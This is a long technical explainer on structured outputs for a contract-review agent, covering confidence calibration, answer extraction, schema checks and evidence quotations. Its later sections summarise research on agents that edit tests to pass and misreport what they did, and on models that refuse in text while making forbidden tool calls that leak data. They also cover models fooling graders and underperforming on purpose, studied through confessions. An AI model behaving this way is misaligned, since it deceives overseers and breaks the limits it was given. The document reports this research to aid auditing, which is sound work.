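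In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated an estimator like Agent A. It always stated 0.5 and had an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Another estimator knew how hard each question was but ignored the answer, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83. An agent can therefore get a good AUROC just by recognising hard questions. Xia and colleagues also tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models. Most gave consistent numbers when the wording changed but had trouble distinguishing answers with different meanings. A developer could check the contract agent for this problem by asking, in separate calls, how confident it is in "permitted" and in "not permitted". High confidence in both would be a bad sign, because the two answers contradict each other.

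### Numbers bunched near the top

Small models often behave much like Agent A but state higher confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, they gave 95 or more for 91.7% of the answers the program could read, although they got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. Two models never went below 50. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68.

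Cacioli also tried a scale of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and five of the seven models then answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. The wording of the prompt was probably more responsible for this than the verbal scale. Cacioli asked the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" with no reasoning or explanation, and many may have done so without properly answering the question. A badly worded confidence field can evidently make the answers less accurate, as well as the stated confidence.

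Calibration is also harder to measure when confidence scores bunch together. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) finds that models mostly use a few round numbers on the 0–100 scale. When nearly all scores fall on two or three values, most of the groups used to compute expected calibration error (ECE) are empty or almost empty, which makes the estimate unreliable.

### Overconfidence in the model's own answers

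A model's confidence can depend on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models multiple-choice questions, each with one of its options given as the answer. The answer appeared in either the model's own turn or the user's. Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn. On a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points.

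The researchers had placed the answers there themselves, so the models hadn't reached them by reasoning. The size of the effect also varied a lot between models. It was 1.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B.

Under the contract schema, the model gives its own verdict and its confidence in that verdict in the same response. A developer could instead leave `confidence` out of the schema, put the verdict in a new user message, and ask the model how likely the verdict is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting answers this way improved calibration without retraining. The method requires a second call, and they didn't test it on closed models or on agents.

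### Better results from newer models

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found much more useful confidence scores. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash answered trivia questions in JSON, with an answer and a confidence in the same object. AUROC was 0.94 for Sonnet and 0.96 for DeepSeek, and ECE was below 0.05 for both. But there were only 99 usable questions, and the models got eight and nine of them wrong, so the AUROC figures are imprecise.

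The same study found that confidence is sensitive to how the question is worded. The researchers kept each answer fixed and asked for the chance that it was right in three equivalent ways, including asking for the chance that it was wrong. Compared with the original wording, each alternative moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8. At that rate, a seemingly harmless edit to the prompt would change how roughly 120 to 270 of the company's 3,000 contracts are handled. A developer should therefore settle on the wording before choosing a threshold, and recheck the threshold if the wording changes.

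Agreement between repeated answers was a weaker signal. Meyer and colleagues generated three more answers to each question and measured confidence as the share that agreed with the original. This measure's AUROC was only 0.79 for Sonnet and 0.77 for DeepSeek. All three extra answers repeated the original mistake in two of Sonnet's eight errors and four of DeepSeek's nine. Running the contract agent twenty times would likewise fail to reveal an error if the agent misread the same clause each time.

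### Training with a calibration reward

A developer can also train a model to state better numbers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence, in separately tagged parts of its response. The reward is the usual point for a right answer minus the squared error from the Brier score:

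$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The model scores highest when its stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, because the last term is then zero. This leaves $p^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore gains nothing by choosing an answer less likely to be right and accurately reporting low confidence in it.

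That guarantee depends on the scoring rule. With a logarithmic rule, another standard way to score probabilities, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 0.5 would score $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or about −0.19, on average. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0, would score 0, so the model would do better by deliberately answering wrong.

The RLCR reward is closely related to the threshold rule. Multiplying all the points in that rule by $1-t$ doesn't change when answering pays, but a right answer now earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$, which is $z - t$ in both cases. Suppose the developer accepts an answer whenever its confidence $c$ is above the threshold. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is

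$$\int_0^c (z - t)\,dt = cz - \frac{c^2}{2}$$

Doubling this gives $2cz - c^2$, which equals the RLCR reward because $z$ is either 0 or 1. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its reward by this kind of averaging. Training with this reward in effect prepares a model for every threshold a developer might choose.

However, RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain. With page 9 missing and both verdicts equally likely, a guess with a stated confidence of 0.5 earns 0.25 on average, while "insufficient evidence" earns at most 0 if the answer key counts it as wrong. The trained agent should still guess, but state a confidence low enough to show that it is guessing.

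Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required information from two paragraphs to answer. They removed none, one or both of these paragraphs. They also tested the trained models on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
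| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with a right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse on the other datasets, which fits the argument that such scoring encourages overconfidence. RLCR improved calibration and discrimination in both settings with almost no loss of accuracy. But an ECE of 0.21 is still large, so a developer can't assume that good calibration on the training task will carry over to contracts.

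### CalibSFT

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) identified a weakness in this kind of training. Before training, models already tend to state a few high confidence values. The three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR reduced calibration error but didn't improve AUROC. The model mostly moved between a few frequently used values until its average confidence was about right, much like Agent A.

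A short formula explains why the bunching persists. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for that value, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The push that training gives to value $i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If a model states 0.3 only once in a thousand responses, $\pi_i$ is 0.001 and training pushes the model only very slightly toward 0.3, even when 0.3 would be the best number to give.

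The final benchmark results are less discouraging than the training curves. RLCR training raised the model's average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.69 on other tasks, so discrimination improved overall but could still be better.

Wang and colleagues propose an extra training stage called CalibSFT, which gets the model used to the whole range of numbers before reinforcement learning begins:

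1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program marks each response.
2. The program replaces each stated confidence with a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own mark of 1 or 0.
3. It selects equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that low and middle values are as common as high ones.
4. The model trains on the confidence values of all the selected responses, but on the reasoning and answers of only the correct ones.

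If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, the target is 0.7 for a right response and 0.2 for a wrong one. The average target is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as the success rate.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
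| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The combination was best on every measure in the table, and CalibSFT also improved four other training methods without lowering average accuracy. Used alone, CalibSFT cut calibration error (ECE) on the other tasks by almost half, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61, a loss that a developer checking only ECE would have missed. All these results come from an 8-billion-parameter model, although a smaller test on a Gemma model showed similar improvements.

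The scale of the confidence field also made a difference. After CalibSFT and RLCR, the ECE on mathematics was 0.16 when the model chose between low, medium and high, 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 9, and 0.09 with two decimal places. AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.86 across the same range. Three labels inevitably lose some detail, so a developer who chooses them to keep a schema tidy may be giving up useful information.

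### Confidence in a schema and in prose

None of these studies isolates the effect of a structured format on stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues used JSON and got informative numbers, while Cacioli asked for a percentage in ordinary text and got almost no informative ones. But Cacioli also tested much smaller models with different instructions, so the difference in results isn't evidence that JSON helps. Direct comparisons of the same model's confidence in a schema and in prose are hard to find.

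*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional storytelling swayed eight models' decisions to approve or deny a request, both with a JSON schema and in free text. The effect was close to zero in both formats (−0.5% with the schema and −0.8% in free text). This is little evidence about the `confidence` field, because stated confidence can differ between formats even when decisions are equally steady.

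The effect could go in either direction. Requiring a number makes the agent state how certain it is, which prose might leave vague, and this could help a program. But prose lets the agent explain what evidence is missing, and doing so first might lower the number it then gives.

A fair test would give the agent the same contracts and fixed verdicts each time, and ask for its confidence from 0 to 100 in a JSON field, on a plain line and in a sentence. The wording, the order of verdict and reasoning, and who states the verdict would also have to stay the same, because each may change the stated confidence. The test should report AUROC as well as ECE, and include enough wrong verdicts to measure AUROC.

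## What a structured answer lets others check

Stated confidence relies on the agent's own judgment, but people and programs can use the other fields to check the answer. They can find the verdict, test whether its value is allowed, compare it with verdicts from other runs, and look up its supporting evidence.

### Finding the answer

A program can read the contract agent's verdict as one value from a `verdict` field, but it has to infer the verdict from phrases such as "there is probably some right to give notice" if the agent answers in prose.

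Kurt's rescoring of saved answers showed that accuracy can depend heavily on the extraction rule. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found an even wider spread with Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. The same answers scored 90.37% when the program took the last number in each response, 87.87% when it took the number after a set marker, and 54.59% when it searched more loosely for phrases and equals signs.

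Asking for an "Answer:" line helps only partly. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open models on 15 tasks, telling them to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer. The researchers compared which answers a pattern-matching program and a large model marked as right. People agreed with the large model's judgments in 97.5% of the cases they checked.

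The program underestimated Llama-3-70B by 30.4 points on mathematics, almost entirely because it couldn't find the model's answers. It also underestimated Qwen3-32B by 23.8 points on multiple-choice questions, which lowered the model's ranking by almost 18 places. On those questions, the program nearly always found an answer but often failed to match it to the answer key. A closed list of verdicts prevents both problems, while an open text field prevents only the first.

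Extraction errors can also make a model seem to improve, as they did in Lyu's comparisons of base and trained models. In *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed language, some models seemed to do better on science and mathematics questions when the language was compressed. But the program could extract answers from only 49% of Gemma-4-E4B's ordinary responses, compared with 88% at the first level of compression. *CAVEWOMAN* therefore leaves out accuracy gains where the program could read fewer than 95% of the ordinary responses.

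A language model can extract answers from free text more reliably than a set of patterns can. *LogicSkills* (2026) used one to extract answers to logic questions, and a check of 100 cases found one clear error and one doubtful case. At that rate, extraction alone would make 30 of the company's 3,000 verdicts wrong, or 60 if doubtful cases are counted as errors. That error rate may be acceptable, but this method requires another model call for every contract.

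A scoring program can also read the answer too early. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models* (Li, Qiu and Xu, September 2026) examined a shortcut for scoring multiple-choice questions. The prompt ends with "Let me think step by step", but the program compares the model's probabilities for the option letters as the next token without letting the model write anything.

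On 4,241 science questions, some with images, this instruction lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 80.76% to 45.48%. When the researchers shuffled the options, the model still chose the first one about 94% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75.24% when the model wrote out its reasoning and a program then extracted the answer. The program found no answer in 215 responses and marked them wrong. About 79% of the other responses were correct, so most of the remaining gap from 80.76% came from how the program read the answers.

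The effect varied by dataset, and on one the same instruction raised accuracy from 93.31% to 99.11%. Li and colleagues advise reading the answer from the location specified in the prompt. A named field makes that easy, although a prompt that requires reasoning first can still conflict with a schema that puts the verdict first.

### Checking types, ranges and combinations

A strict schema fixes the types and permitted values. The developer's program can check rules that the provider doesn't enforce, such as the range of `confidence` and whether the status matches the verdict. For the contract agent, it could also check that `clause` appears in the table of contents.

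The developer writes these rules once and can run them on all 3,000 contracts. If an answer fails, the program identifies the field that caused the problem and can send it back to the agent or to a person.

### Comparing runs and models

A program can compare `verdict` fields directly, so the company could give each contract to two models and have a person read only the ones where the models disagree.

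Other fields need more flexible comparisons. *ExtractBench* (February 2026) attaches a comparison rule to each field. Identifiers must match exactly, amounts can differ by a small margin, and a language model judges whether two names mean the same thing, as with "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation".

Disagreements can also reveal a badly written schema. *ExtractBench* (July 2026) built its answer key by running several extraction systems on the same real documents. If all of them returned the same value, it became a candidate answer. If they disagreed, the researchers checked whether the field's description allowed more than one sensible reading. If it did, they rewrote the description. Otherwise, a reviewer checked the page.

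In the contract case, one model might return clause "9" and another "9.2". If the schema doesn't mention subclauses, both could have read the contract correctly.

The team used systems from different families because similar systems tend to make the same mistakes. This also limits what can be learned from running one model repeatedly.

### Tying each value to its source

To make the contract verdict easier to verify, the developer can add fields for a page number and a quotation. A complete contract might produce this answer:

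```json
{
  "reason": "Clause 9.2 lets the customer end the contract early.",
  "page": 9,
  "quote": "The Customer may terminate this Agreement at any time on sixty days' written notice.",
  "status": "answered",
  "verdict": "permitted",
  "clause": "9.2",
  "confidence": 0.9
}
```

A short Python program can check whether the quotation occurs in the document:

```python
import re

def tidy(text):
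    return re.sub(r"\s+", " ", text).strip().lower()

def check(answer, pages):
    if answer["status"] != "answered":
        return "send to a person"
    if answer["verdict"] is None:
        return "reject: no verdict"
    quote = tidy(answer["quote"] or "")
    if len(quote) < 30:
        return "reject: quotation missing or too short"
    if quote not in tidy(pages.get(answer["page"], "")):
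        return "reject: quotation not on the cited page"
    return "pass"
```

`pages` holds the text of each page under its printed number. The program looks for the quotation on the cited page, ignoring capitalization and line breaks. The minimum length stops an agent from passing with a single common word. In the incomplete scan, `pages` has no entry for page 9, so the program rejects any quotation attributed to that page.

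This catches invented quotations, but a real quotation can still fail to support the verdict. The agent could quote the sentence in clause 4 that mentions "notice under clause 9" and conclude that the contract permits early termination. It could also quote "The Customer may terminate this Agreement" and leave out "only if the Supplier becomes insolvent". A person would notice either problem by reading the cited page, which is much faster than reading the whole contract.

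Poor scans cause the opposite error. If the text recognition software misreads one letter, the program rejects a correct quotation. The developer could allow small differences, but "may terminate" and "may not terminate" also differ by only a few characters. Sending near matches to a person is safer.

The July ExtractBench measures how well current systems cite evidence. It contains 370 business documents with 4,869 pages. For each value, systems must give the source page and draw a box around the source text. A system gets credit for a location only if the value is right and the area shared by its box and the correct box is at least half of the total area the two cover. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for five of the 14 systems.

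| System | Correct values | Correct value and page | Correct value and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6% | 84.9% | 46.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 90.4% | 71.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8% | 0% | 0% |

General models and coding agents scored zero for evidence because they don't return page numbers or boxes by default. These zeros don't measure how well they would do if a developer added a `page` field and asked them to fill it in. The columns also cover different sets of documents, because the team scored evidence only where it had verified the correct boxes.

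Even the best specialised system located fewer than half of the values precisely. Another system, Extend, had a page score of 61.7% on documents of up to 10 pages but zero on those with more than 50. The benchmark's creators also make LlamaExtract, which ranked first, so an independent test would be useful.

A reviewer checking a contract would usually need only the right page and an exact quotation. Boxes are more useful for forms and tables, where the same number may appear several times on one page.

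### Valid objects with wrong contents

An answer can pass all these checks and still be wrong. For one of the five document types in the February ExtractBench, 90% of the outputs were valid, but only 12.5% of the fields had acceptable values. The benchmark has only 35 documents, so these figures could easily change with a larger sample.

On financial reports with 369 fields, none of the six models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced any valid output. A program can detect that failure immediately. The contract schema is short enough to avoid it, so the bigger concern for its developer is a valid object with the wrong verdict.

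The best way to estimate that risk is to have a person check a random sample of accepted answers. Checking only rejected or low-confidence answers would miss wrong answers that were given with high confidence and include real quotations.

### Explanations that leave something out

The `reason` field may not give the real cause of a verdict. The agent might choose "permitted" because most supply contracts in its training data allow early termination, and then cite clause 4 as the reason.

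Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions but gave other reasons for choosing it. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) also cites later work by Chen and colleagues, who put hints about the answer in the prompt. When models used a hint, the rate at which their reasoning mentioned it was often below 20%.

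*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) compared what agents running on seven models reasoned, did and reported in 20 small coding tasks. In each task, one of five tests contradicted the written specification. The prompt told agents to follow the specification but also said that a task counted as accepted only when every test passed. Agents cheated if they edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the contradictory one. At the end, each agent submitted a report to the user.

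Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the conflict in 238 of 240 runs. The other five models cheated in 65% to 100% of their runs, for a total of 467 cheating runs. In 97% of these, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but it explained the conflict clearly in its report in only 30%. In 22%, the agent claimed or implied in its report that the code followed the specification.

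The models that cheated differed widely in what they disclosed. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in none of its 120. An auditor who read only Gemini's reports would have learned very little about what it had done.

Ozer and Nti designed this comparison after reading the transcripts and used two language models as judges. One judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also among the models that cheated. However, whether an agent had cheated was classified from its code alone, and the judges agreed well on what the reports disclosed.

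A simple keyword search flagged only 95 reports, whereas the judges found at least partial disclosure in 259. Some reports called the special case a "compatibility value", a phrase that a search for words such as "conflict" would miss. A required field for contradictions between the tests and the specification would be easier to find, although an agent could still fill it in misleadingly.

Changing the instructions worked much better. With one added sentence that gave the specification priority and allowed agents to report a conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. Like an escape value, the sentence gave agents an acceptable way to finish without meeting an impossible requirement.

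### Refusals in text and actions through tools

An agent's final message can also differ from what the agent did with its tools. Cartagena and Teixeira tested this in February 2026 with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models simulated tools in six fields, such as finance and law, and mostly asked for data that the models weren't allowed to access. They varied the system prompt and analysed 17,420 runs, counting the cases where a model refused in its final message but had made a forbidden tool call.

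All six models sometimes did this. With a neutral prompt, it happened in 21% of GPT-5.2's runs and 2% to 8% of the other models' runs. A prompt that stressed safety lowered GPT-5.2's rate to 7%, but the six models together still did it in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs with that prompt.

When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call alongside 79% of its refusals, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 also sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message while putting the real values in a tool call's arguments.

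Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they sound. The researchers scored the last message, which came after the tool calls, so a model could have requested a record and then declined to share it. But someone who read only the refusal wouldn't know about the request.

In *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues examined whether a model that refuses a request in chat also avoids unsafe actions when it has tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts in four fields and tested five open models. Each request came in three versions, one for chat and two for use with tools. A program checked the tool calls against 20 forbidden actions.

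| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% |

The last column shows results for the ordinary tool version, without added pressure in the prompt. These figures compare separate runs, so the models didn't refuse and act in the same response. The tool prompts also named specific tools, which may account for some of the difference. Command R7B's rate is low partly because it rarely used tools. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

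In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues tested which part of a tool setup changes refusal. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests and added the parts of an agent's prompt step by step. Describing the model as an agent had little consistent effect. Showing the tools lowered refusal in every model, even when the prompt told the model to respond in conversation. When the prompt showed the tools and told the model to act, refusal was 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower than in chat.

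The models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests when tools were present. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that the models detect the harm but need a stronger signal before they refuse. But they measured refusal differently in the two settings, using a judge model in chat and checking for harmful tool calls when tools were present, which could affect the size of the measured drop in refusals.

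These studies show that a developer shouldn't assume that refusal results from chat apply to an agent with tools. None of them tested a submit tool, which only delivers an answer, so they don't show that adding one would make the contract agent less safe.

For an auditor, the final object is therefore only part of the record. Suppose that the surrounding program logged these steps:

```text
open_page(8)   -> text of page 8
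open_page(9)   -> error: page not found
open_page(10)  -> text of page 10
submit(verdict="permitted", clause="9", confidence=0.7)
```

The submitted verdict looks normal even though the agent's attempt to read page 9 returned an error. An auditor who saw the calls without their results would probably assume the agent had read the page. The agent might also have written in its text that it guessed from clause 4. An auditor therefore needs the text, the calls and their results to work out what happened. The surrounding program should record the log, because an agent's own account can leave things out.

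### Confessions as a second template

OpenAI has tested a template designed for this kind of oversight. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a separate report that the model writes after its answer. This report, called a confession, has three parts:

- the instructions and goals that the answer should have met;
- an assessment of whether it met each one, with reasons;
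- any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

One of the contract agent's goals might be to base its verdict on the termination clause. In its confession, the agent could report that it failed to do so because page 9 was missing, even if the original schema allowed only two verdicts.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write these confessions. A separate model scored each confession for honesty and completeness, and that score had no effect on the reward for the main answer. The trained model could therefore earn a reward for admitting that it had cheated without losing any reward it had gained by cheating.

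*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why confessions might encourage honesty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard coding task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader has the higher expected reward. If a false denial in the confession also has a 50% chance of success, admitting the trick has the higher expected reward whenever the grader accepts a true admission more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, because the model can point to the trick it used.

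An OpenAI experiment supported this idea. OpenAI trained a model to write sentences of specified lengths, using a grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to add labels such as "(12)" to sentences of the wrong length, which fooled the grader. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet the model eventually reported almost all of its failures in them.

In tests that OpenAI designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it failed to report must be higher.

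A summary from DeepLearning.AI, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, gives a breakdown for five tests of hallucination, meaning invented content:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model failed to confess to about 7% of its hallucinations (2.9 out of 42.1). It also falsely confessed in about 21% of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated (11.0 out of 53.2). If that rate applied to the company's 2,850 complete contracts, people would have to review about 590 false confessions. The real number could be very different, since these tests didn't involve contracts.

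Training mainly made the model more likely to admit misbehaviour that had occurred. But confessions seemed to get worse on one test, where the model had a reason to underperform on purpose. Barak and colleagues found that it often admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that it had done so to avoid a penalty for scoring too well. The tests provoked bad behaviour in the answer but didn't necessarily give the model a reason to lie about it afterwards, so the improvement may partly reflect more thorough reports rather than greater honesty.

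Most developers can't train a closed model this way, though they can ask for a similar report in a second call. Such self-reports may be unreliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in hypothetical situations. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, and they understated harmful behaviour. Reporting on an answer that is still in the model's input should be easier, but models can also confess falsely. In *Did you lie?* (2026), when asked about four traits it had not been trained to have, Llama-3.3-70B confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models.

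Confessions don't prevent bad behaviour, and OpenAI describes its experiment as a small proof of concept. They also don't replace the model's reasoning as evidence. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring program confessions instead of reasoning or alongside it, the results improved in some tests and worsened in many others. They note that a fixed form may miss problems nobody thought to ask about, such as a contract page that came from an old draft.
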